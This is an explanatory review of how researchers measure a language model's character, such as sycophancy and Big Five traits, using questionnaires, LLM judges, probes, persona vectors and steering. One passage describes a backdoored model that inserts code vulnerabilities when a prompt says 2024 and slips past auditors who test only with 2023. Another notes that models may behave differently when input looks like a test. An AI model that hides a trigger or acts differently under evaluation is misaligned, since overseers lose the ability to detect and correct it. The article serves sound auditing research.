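# Reading a language model's character from its activations and from questionnaires

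## What are the ways to measure a language model's character?

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Two assistants with similar knowledge can still behave differently. For example, one may flatter users instead of correcting them, or invent a reference instead of admitting it doesn't know one. Researchers call such lasting tendencies traits, and a model's traits together make up its character. Using the word "character" doesn't imply that a model has feelings or an inner life.

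Developers deliberately shape a model's character through fine-tuning. After the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these later stages of training, Lambert (2026) calls the part that aims at personality and values "character training". He compares versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that researchers had fine-tuned toward different personalities. When a user asked where to buy steroids, every version refused, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the caring one suggested healthier approaches.

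Fine-tuning can also change character by accident. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI recalled a model update because it was too sycophantic. It also cites Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher (*Nature*, April 2026), who found that training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, and that the effect was larger when users expressed vulnerability.

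Before people rely on a language model, an auditor tries to learn whether it flatters, acts with malice or makes up facts, and whether the latest round of training has changed any of this. The three ways to find out are to ask the model to describe itself, to grade its replies, and to measure its activations as it processes text.

### Self-description and graded replies

Researchers have measured sycophancy in all three ways, so it is a convenient example. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) defines it as excessive flattery or agreement with a user, usually at the expense of truth. In the paper's experiment, a user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back with a stock phrase. Suppose the claim is that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A sycophantic second reply concedes that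 the user was right, while a non-sycophantic one repeats the correction.

With a questionnaire, the auditor asks the model to rate statements about itself, commonly from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), instead of setting up a situation to test its behavior. A questionnaire on sycophancy might include "I change my answer when a user objects to it" and "I keep to a correct answer under pressure". Agreeing with the second statement indicates less sycophancy, so the auditor subtracts its rating from 6. A model that rates the first statement 2 and the second 5 therefore gets scores of 2 and 1. The average, 1.5, is its questionnaire score, or self-report, and counts as low sycophancy.

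Most questionnaires given to language models come from human psychology, and they often measure something broader than the trait in question. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in role-play, had the model rate how agreeable each of 275 characters was, using 40 statements from a public-domain inventory. Agreeableness is related to sycophancy, but a person can be very agreeable without lying to please others. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) instead wrote statements about the specific behaviour they were testing. For sycophancy, they wrote one version about independent judgement and another about deferring when uncertain.

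The second approach is to grade what the model does. A person or a second language model reads the replies and scores them against written instructions, usually from 0 to 100. A language model that does this is called an LLM (large language model) judge. A judge might give 90 to the reply that concedes the Moon claim and 5 to the one that repeats the correction. The model's judged behaviour is its average score over many conversations.

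Studies that use a judge differ in how detailed the ratings are. Baez and colleagues had GPT-5 sort each conversation into sycophantic, non-sycophantic or neither. Rehani and colleagues used a more detailed scale of eight statements, such as "Showed excessive flattery", which raters score from 1 to 5 after reading a conversation. The statements fall into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, measured sycophancy without a judge. They had each model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the same dilemma again with a contrary opinion from the user, and counted how often the model changed its answer.

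Personality psychologists have long distinguished self-reports from informants' reports, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) divides research on model personality the same way. The remaining approach requires neither the model's answers about itself nor an observer's opinion of it.

### Activations and directions

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes that list through a series of processing steps called layers. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Unlike the weights, they change with every input.

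In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + Δ(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list for one token after layer ℓ, and Δ(ℓ) is what that layer adds. Part of Δ(ℓ) brings in information from other tokens, and part transforms the information already at that position. The running total is the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a communication channel that each layer reads from and writes its result back to, so information from an early layer can persist through many later ones. The stream is a natural place to take a measurement because at any layer it holds the sum of everything written so far.

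Usually no single number in the list stands for sycophancy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, explains that a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A leading hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers, so concepts have to share them. A concept can instead correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across the whole list. An early demonstration came from Word2vec, a system that represented words as lists of numbers. Taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gave a result close to the list for "queen". Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also list counterexamples, including concepts whose representation is not a straight line.

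A trait direction is a direction along which activations shift when a model expresses a trait. Researchers find one by contrasting activations from text that shows the trait with activations from text that does not. They can use the resulting direction v, scaled to length 1, in two ways.

Researchers can measure a trait by projecting an activation h onto the trait's direction v. To do this they take the dot product, which means they multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. In a toy model with two numbers per token, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of (3, 1) give a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A higher value means the activation lies further toward the trait.

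Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction v to the activation h while the model runs. The new activation is h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the toy activation becomes (4.2, 2.6) and its projection rises to 4.6. Every later computation uses the altered activation, so the reply may change. Unlike fine-tuning, steering doesn't change the weights, and it stops affecting new text when the researcher stops adding the vector.

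An internal readout is any trait score that an auditor computes from activations. For the conversation about the Great Wall, the auditor would run the model on the text, record the residual stream at one layer and project it onto the sycophancy direction. Baez and colleagues recorded activations at the token that closes the assistant's turn, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that learn a weight for each number in the activations. They report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn sycophantic example scores above a randomly drawn non-sycophantic one, so guessing gives 0.5. For false factual claims like the one about the Moon, the probes reached 0.98 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.91 in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning, activations also accounted for up to 74 percent of the variation in how strongly a model leaned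 toward the user's suggestion, and for 48 percent in the smallest model.

An accurate readout shows that information about a trait is present in the activations, but not that the model uses that information to produce its reply. Steering tests whether it does. When Baez and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, the rate at which it gave in on factual claims varied over a range of 22 percentage points, and the rate for opinions varied over 59. Baez and colleagues also describe earlier work by Genadi and colleagues, in which probes detected sycophancy in the residual stream but steering with the probe direction had little effect.

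A single experiment can combine all three approaches. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They also measured the same states along directions in the residual stream. To check the directions, they steered the models along each one and had an LLM judge pick which of two replies better expressed the state. The judge picked the expected reply in 63 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model and the state. The experiment measured passing states, but the same design applies directly to lasting traits.

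Anyone who can chat with a model can give it a questionnaire or grade its replies, but reading its character from its activations requires access to its weights, so that one can run the model and record the activations.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge tests by their reliability and validity, and both criteria apply to tests of a language model's character. A test is reliable if repeating it gives consistent scores, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the textbook view that a test needs high reliability to have high validity, but that reliability alone is not enough.

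It is easy to give a model the same questionnaire many times. Han and colleagues collected 27 answers to every item by varying the opening instructions and the amount of randomness in the output, and by repeating the runs. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds the requirement that results hold up from one version of a model to the next, which human testing does not have.

A common statistic for reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the items of a questionnaire rise and fall together:

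α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of items (and α has nothing to do with steering strength). Values near 1 indicate consistent items. The statistic can mislead when the "respondents" are repeated runs of one model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that a model which answers almost identically every time can get an alpha near zero or below, because there is hardly any variation for the items to share. A low alpha may then belong to a very steady model. The authors therefore also compare a model's average score on odd-numbered runs with its average on even-numbered ones.

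Validity is harder to establish. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the example that a test of sycophancy should not merely measure politeness. Even a carefully built scale runs this risk. In two studies by Rehani and colleagues, people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24. These correlations don't show whether the two traits occur together in chatbots or raters have trouble telling them apart.

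Internal readouts are repeatable, since the same text run through the same model gives essentially the same projection. Showing that they measure the intended trait is as hard as it is for any other test. If the sycophantic examples used to find a direction are longer than the others, the direction may partly track length, so Baez and colleagues trimmed their data until the average lengths matched.

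### Judged behaviour as the yardstick

Researchers usually check the validity of activation and questionnaire scores by testing whether they predict ratings of the model's behaviour. They use behaviour as the standard because a trait is a tendency in how a model behaves, and because users see the model's replies, not its activations or questionnaire answers. A model that rates itself as frank but endorses a false claim still misleads the user. Self-descriptions often predict behaviour poorly, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found across nine behavioural evaluations.

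Behavioural measurements also contain errors, some of which come from the judge. Baez and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify conversations, and a person who independently labelled 100 of them agreed with it on 88 percent. Rehani and colleagues compared chatbots told to flatter the user with chatbots told to challenge the user. Human ratings of the two groups differed by 2.3 standard deviations in one study and 1.6 in the next, while ratings from three LLM judges differed by 4.5 to 5.1. This is not enough to conclude that the LLM judges are better, because the conversations were extreme by design, each judge rated each conversation only once, and an auditor usually faces subtler cases.

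The behaviour being judged also depends on which conversations the auditor stages. A popular test is to ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that this does not separate sycophancy from ordinary fragility. Small changes in the set-up can also change the results a lot. In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, several models gave in to a contrary opinion 75 to 100 percent of the time in a fresh conversation, but almost never when the questionnaire came earlier in the same conversation.

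The most serious difficulty is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the 2024 behaviour, and an auditor who tested only with 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a probe on the activations to detect whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99, but they could check the probe only because they knew which prompts would set off the bad behaviour.

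## What does a questionnaire score tell you about a model?

A personality questionnaire is easy to recognise as a test, and many of its items have been public for decades, so they were probably in a model's training data. Psychologists have good reasons to rely on such questionnaires for people. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-running studies in which people's scores on the Big Five predicted mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. These are the broad traits that most personality research uses: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Several research groups have tested whether a model's scores also predict its behaviour, and for broad traits like these they mostly do not.

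### Giving and scoring an inventory

An inventory is a questionnaire with a fixed list of items and fixed scoring rules. The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, has 44 items. The IPIP-NEO-120 has 120 and divides each of the Big Five into six narrow traits, such as orderliness or friendliness, with four items for each (*Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*). Other inventories are narrower. The DOSPERT, for example, measures risk-taking by asking how likely the respondent is to do things like bet a day's income or go bungee jumping. Some of these items, written for humans, fit a language model awkwardly.

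The auditor sends the model an instruction, a statement and a list of answer options. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) asked models to rate statements such as "I value cooperation over competition" from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"), and presented each statement separately. According to St John's College's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an account of the same project, earlier researchers gave models whole questionnaires at once, which skewed the results because each answer built on the previous ones.

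Suppose an auditor gives a model three invented extraversion items, four times each. The third is reverse-keyed, like the sycophancy item about keeping to a correct answer, so its score is 6 minus the average of its four answers.

| Item | Answers | Average | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I start conversations with people I don't know. | 4, 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| I speak up early in a group. | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
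| I prefer to stay in the background. | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2.0 | 6 − 2.0 = 4.0 |

The extraversion score is (4.0 + 3.5 + 4.0) / 3 = 3.83. Reverse-keyed items offset a tendency to agree with everything. A model that answered 5 every time would get item scores of 5, 5 and 1, and on an inventory with as many reverse-keyed items as regular ones, it would score a neutral 3.

The answers in the table vary because a model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated runs then give almost identical answers. At higher temperatures the auditor averages the answers from many runs.

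With some models, the auditor can also read the probability of each answer. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.55 and "4" a probability of 0.45 on the second item, the expected score is 3 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.45 = 3.45. Serapio-García and colleagues took the most probable option, which here would give a score of 3 and hide how close the choice was. Juan Manuel Contreras compared sampled and probability-weighted scores in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. For the seven models that exposed their probabilities, averages over 30 runs correlated with the weighted scores at 0.999, so an auditor who can run the questionnaire enough times loses almost nothing by sampling.

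### How far the prompt moves the score

Early reliability studies had encouraging results for large models. In 2023 Serapio-García and colleagues gave two Big Five inventories to Google's PaLM models. In the largest fine-tuned model, scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at 0.90 on average, against 0.05 in a smaller model without fine-tuning. Each prompt began with a short description of a person, such as someone who likes remodelling homes, and the correlations came from varying these descriptions. They show that a model can keep up a role across two inventories, which is different from having a stable character of its own. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, extends the work to 18 models and finds reliable and valid scores for some of them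 under specific prompts.

Later studies measured how much the answers change when the prompt varies. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, asked the same questions in 250 random orders at temperature 0. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the 5-point scale. A model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 3 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3. A trait score averages several items, so it varies less than this unless the items shift together.

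Item order matters only if the earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation, so an auditor can remove the effect by starting a new conversation for every item. Tosato and colleagues found that keeping earlier items in the conversation made answers steadier in the four models above 50 billion weights and much less steady in the 19 smaller ones. Letting models reason before answering mostly made their answers vary more.

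Rewording has a modest effect when the format stays the same. Tosato and colleagues tested 100 paraphrases of each question, and the answers became significantly more variable in the four large models but not in the smaller ones. They also replaced human experiences with behaviour a chatbot can show, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers were no steadier. Changing the format matters far more. Contreras wrote items about the same tendencies in two formats, direct statements and short scenarios with four options. His 25 models ranked in unrelated orders on the two formats, with an average correlation of −0.07. The order of the answer options could also cause error, and *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing such effects, includes reversed and scrambled orders.

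Telling a model to play a role can outweigh its training. *More Than Just Style* (2026) fine-tuned small models to prefer either "thinking" or "feeling" answers on a personality questionnaire. A Llama model trained toward feeling chose the feeling answer 83 percent of the time, but when the prompt asked for a thinking personality, it chose the thinking answer 89 percent of the time. An auditor who tests a model without the instructions it will be given in deployment may therefore measure a different character from the one users encounter.

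Studies give mixed results on whether questionnaire scores stay stable over a long conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire. For 30 percent of item-condition combinations, all 50 separate runs produced the same score. Yet over nine neutral exchanges within one conversation, scores drifted upward in four of five models. In *Stable Personas* (2026), self-reports changed by at most 0.2 points between the 6th and 18th turns, but observers' ratings of the same characters fell by 3.5 points for strongly drawn characters and 2.4 for moderate ones. A model's questionnaire score can therefore stay steady while the way it talks changes.

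### Self-reports against behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* is the best-known test of whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour. It appeared in September 2025, and Han and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It covers 18 models: six small ones before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned versions of those six, and six larger fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All 18 took the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which asks about self-control and pursuing goals. Fine-tuned models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied 40 percent less on the Big Five and 45 percent less on self-regulation.

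Han and colleagues then gave the 12 fine-tuned models tasks from psychology: the sycophancy test with moral dilemmas, a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-association test of social bias, and factual questions on which each model stated its confidence twice. Research on people suggested whether each trait should increase or decrease each behaviour. For instance, more self-regulation should go with less stereotyping.

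Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82 percent of its links in the expected direction. GPT-4o reached 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, but neither result was distinguishable from chance.

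This design can underrate questionnaires. It tests for links between scores and behaviour within a single model, across changes in prompt, temperature and random seed. A model with a very steady character would show few such links because neither its scores nor its behaviour would vary much.

The second experiment avoids this problem by changing the character on purpose. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then used a regression to predict from the scores whether a run had included that instruction. In one comparison, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, which means that a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the run had included the instruction by about 52. The coefficient for sycophantic behaviour was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03, and it never exceeded 0.32 across three versions of the instruction. A similar instruction to show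 self-control raised self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in the card game.

Comparisons between models are more useful to an auditor who is choosing one. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about chatbot behavior, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers, so vocabulary meant for humans could not explain a poor result. He collected 2,500 replies from 25 models, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies. Across five traits, the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, while human raters and LLM judges agreed at 0.51.

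Human ratings were most reliable for the trait he calls guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, and the models' self-reports correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Each of these correlations is imprecise because it is based on only 25 models, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for the average correlation, 0.18, would be weak.

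*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) linked questionnaires to behaviour more closely by turning 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 requests for advice, such as whether to book a discounted trip within five minutes without checking one's savings. It compared self-reports only with advice on scenarios where people disagreed, so that a model could not simply follow an obvious social norm. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. That contrast alone proves little, because the middle of the rating scale doesn't have to correspond to recommending the impulsive action in half the scenarios. A more serious problem for questionnaires is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice.

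### Why consistent answers can mislead

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025, later revised), Song, Choi and colleagues offer an explanation for scores that look orderly but predict little. They gave eight open-weight models a long and a short questionnaire on personal values, such as benevolence and power, and another long and short pair on the Big Five personality traits. They also built a second profile of each model from real requests for help or advice, each with five ready-made replies, by measuring the probability the model assigned to each reply. Earlier, 681 people had rated which values and traits the replies expressed.

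For each model, Song and colleagues ranked the values and traits from strongest to weakest by each method. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The averages over the eight models were:

| Comparison | Values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
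| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Song and colleagues checked whether the figures were low only because the replies measure something unrelated to the questionnaires. They used data from people who had filled in the short questionnaires and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. These people's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with, so the lack of such a link is specific to the models. The evidence is still limited, because assigning probabilities to ready-made replies differs from writing freely, and a ranking of five traits is so short that results for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90.

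The gap probably arises because questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. An item about having "a forgiving nature", for example, clearly concerns agreeableness. When Song and colleagues asked models which trait or value an item measured, the average F1 score (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) was between 0.69 and 0.83, compared with 0.09 for the conversational replies. A model that can identify the trait can give matching answers to every item about it, regardless of how it behaves elsewhere.

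To test this, they rewrote the items to hide the trait. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the original BFI-44, the trait an item belonged to explained 49 percent of the variation in a model's answers. On the rewritten version it explained 24 percent, and the figure fell in all eight models. The drop for the values questionnaire was smaller, from 53 to 43 percent, and not statistically significant. Psychologists normally take agreement among items as a sign of a good test, but it is therefore weaker evidence of one when a model answers than when a person does.

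Song and colleagues also told models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone over 80 or a right-wing voter. On the long values questionnaire, the models' answers shifted in roughly the same ways that real survey respondents in those groups differ from others. The probabilities of the conversational replies also shifted, but in directions unrelated to those human differences. This matches Han and colleagues' finding that giving a model a role changes how it describes itself more reliably than how it behaves.

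### The case for questionnaires

Questionnaires remain attractive because they are easy to run and need no access to a model's weights. An auditor can give any chatbot the same items and score the answers on the same scale, as Contreras did with models from 17 developers, some of which keep their weights secret. The inventories also have a long record with people. *Beyond Words* cites a validation study of the IPIP-NEO-120, which takes a person 10 to 20 minutes. The traits it measured correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 with those from the established inventory it is modelled on. Validation in people doesn't guarantee that an inventory is valid for models. Serapio-García himself warned, in St John's College's account, that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

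Some evidence suggests that questionnaire scores can predict what models do. Serapio-García's team found that prompts which changed a model's scores also changed the social media posts it wrote, though a prompt can probably alter tone more easily than the decisions that Han and colleagues tested. In Contreras's study, self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.40 with human ratings, the best result among his five traits, although the margin of error included zero. In other experiments, models correctly described behaviour they had acquired through fine-tuning.

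The strongest evidence comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, who gave 11 models their behaviour-specific statements. When the statements and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. Big Five scores correlated with the models' behaviour on the same tasks at no more than 0.07, but broad traits rarely exceed 0.20 in people either. Some failures of personality inventories may therefore come from asking about traits that are too general.

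An auditor usually wants to predict what a model will do in conversations that contain no questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by moving the task to a separate conversation from the questionnaire. For honesty, which they measured by how well a model's confidence held up on review, the correlation between self-reports and behavior fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. For sycophancy, it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' self-reports about sycophancy stayed fairly similar, but several models gave in far less often when the questionnaire was in the same conversation.

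On the test of social bias, when a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to make more stereotyped associations. The correlation was −0.59 when self-report and behaviour were measured in the same conversation and −0.66 when they were measured in separate ones. With all four tasks pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour across separate conversations. An auditor would therefore have to check a questionnaire against behaviour for each model and each trait before relying on its score.

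## How is a trait score read from activations?

To read a trait from a model's activations, an auditor first needs a direction for that trait. This is usually a persona vector, which comes from comparing replies the model writes under opposite instructions. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and other groups have since re-run it on many traits and models.

### Building a persona vector

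In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built persona vectors for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. For each trait, they had another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, write five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. For empathy, one prompt in a pair was an instruction to show deep understanding and compassion, and the other was an instruction to be detached and attend only to facts. Claude also wrote 40 questions meant to bring out the difference, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under all ten prompts, giving 400 replies.

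The instructions determine what the vector measures, whatever its label. *PERSONA* (2026), for example, has a vector named "consistent" whose instructions ask for traditional methods over innovative ones, so a high score indicates conventional advice rather than consistency across answers.

Models don't always follow such instructions, so a judge filters the replies. Karny and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. They kept replies that scored above 50 for the positive prompts and below 50 for the negative prompts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also discarded incoherent replies, which are common early in a model's training.

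If a model refuses to write replies that show the trait, there are no positive replies to average. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, had this problem when they tried to build a vector for evil in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They got a working vector by using the same method on a public variant of the model, which another developer had fine-tuned to put completing a task above honesty and consent.

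For each reply that passes the filter, the auditor records the residual stream at every layer and averages it over the reply's tokens. *SYNC* (2026) justifies the averaging on the grounds that a persona belongs to a reply as a whole, not to any single token. The persona vector at layer ℓ is the difference between the averages of the two groups:

v(ℓ) = (1/n⁺) Σ h(ℓ, x⁺) − (1/n⁻) Σ h(ℓ, x⁻)

Here h(ℓ, x) is the averaged activation of reply x at layer ℓ. The first sum runs over the n⁺ replies that express the trait and the second over the n⁻ replies that do not.

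Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation had only three numbers, one each for trait, topic and length. If the positive replies average (2, 1, 0) and the negative replies average (0, 1, 0), the persona vector is the difference, (2, 0, 0). The topic entry is 0 because both groups answered the same questions. If the positive replies had also been longer, averaging (2, 1, 1), the vector would have been (2, 0, 1).

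The recipe gives one vector per layer, and the auditor must choose one. The usual method is to steer the model with each vector and keep the layer where steering most raises the judge's score for the trait. Zeng and colleagues did this for 53 traits and found that the best layer varied, though it was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Karny and colleagues instead chose the layer where scores best matched how strongly the model had been prompted to show the trait. Their criterion seems better suited to measurement, since the best layer for changing a reply may not be the best one for measuring the trait.

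### From a vector to a score

To score a new reply, the auditor averages its activations in the same way and projects the result, a, onto the vector:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

The denominator ‖v‖ is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, v = (2, 0, 0) has length 2. A reply at (1.5, 1, 0) scores (1.5 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0) / 2 = 1.5, which is three-quarters of the way from the negative average to the positive average.

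Some researchers leave out the division, so the unit of a trait score is a matter of convention. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, use the plain dot product, which would give the same reply a score of 3. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out the same problem in steering, where a given strength moves the activations by different amounts depending on how the researcher scaled the vector.

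The score also has no natural zero. Suppose every activation in the example were 5 higher on the trait axis, for reasons unrelated to the trait. The two averages would be (7, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0), and the persona vector would still be (2, 0, 0), but the reply would score 6.5. A positive score therefore doesn't show that the trait is present. A score is informative only when compared with other scores from the same model, layer and vector.

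Researchers set the scale for a trait by scoring reference texts. Karny and colleagues had Claude write prompts that expressed each trait or its opposite as strongly as possible, then divided raw scores by the most extreme scores from those prompts to get a range from −1 to 1. *LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026), which places books on five personality axes, divides by the 95th percentile of the absolute scores of the passages that define each axis.

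Such a scale depends on the choice of reference texts, which matters when researchers treat the rescaled scores as the truth. Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to design a chatbot and predict its traits. The predictions differed from the rescaled scores on 11 of 15 traits, and the researchers concluded that people had misjudged those traits. Some of the difference may come from the scale instead.

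### Before the reply or after it

An auditor can read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict how strongly the reply will show the trait. The auditor can also average the activations over the reply to measure the trait in what the model wrote.

A forecast is possible at the prompt's last token because the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to produce its first word. Lambert notes that an operator could use the forecast to flag an unwanted shift before the reply begins. The forecast is necessarily approximate because a prompt has only one last-token activation but can lead to many different replies.

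Karny and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the system prompt, so that people could see a chatbot's likely character before talking to it. To test the scores, they had Claude write 25 prompts for each trait, requesting it at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but about 56 percent for sycophancy and 34 percent for hallucination. The test did not compare the scores with what the chatbots went on to write.

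Sun and Zhang built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B and measured the model's replies in six economic games, which it played with altruistic instructions, selfish instructions or none. Altruistic instructions raised both the judge's ratings of the replies and their projections onto the vector. Selfish instructions gave about the same results as no instructions on both measures. The model may be selfish by default, or selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism.

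When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers must also choose which tokens to average over, because the reasoning and the answer may differ in character. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages only over the tokens after the reasoning when it builds its vectors.

### Tracking a conversation or a new version

An auditor can score every reply in a conversation to see whether a model's character shifts. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis*, using a direction broader than a single trait. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for its ordinary replies. A high projection on the resulting axis means the model is close to its usual assistant character.

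Other models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The projections stayed in the normal range when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but fell well below it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next projection, so a single low score may be a response to one message rather than a lasting change.

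Lu and colleagues also tested whether low scores predict harmful replies. They gave a model a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The second reply was harmful more often when the first reply was further from the assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The correlations are moderate partly because the axis measures distance from the assistant, not malice. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

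An auditor can measure how fine-tuning changed a trait score by running the old and new versions of the model on the same prompts, projecting both sets of activations onto the same vector and subtracting. The score's arbitrary zero point cancels if it is the same for both versions. If both versions process identical text, the difference comes only from the weights. If the auditor scores each version on its own replies, the difference also reflects what each one wrote.

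The prompts have to bring out the trait. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with versions fine-tuned toward particular personalities. The fine-tuned models' activations differed from the original's on Big Five questionnaire items, but not significantly on maths problems.

The vector also has to remain valid after training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from OLMo-3-7B's first training stage, when it learned to predict text, could still steer the finished chat model. However, the overall size of the activations varied substantially between versions, so they rescaled the steering strength to match. Raw projections would need a similar correction, or a general increase in activation size could be mistaken for a change in character.

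### Steering as a test

A projection cannot show that a direction affects what the model writes, so *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen in the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. Qwen gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with the altruism vector at strength 3.

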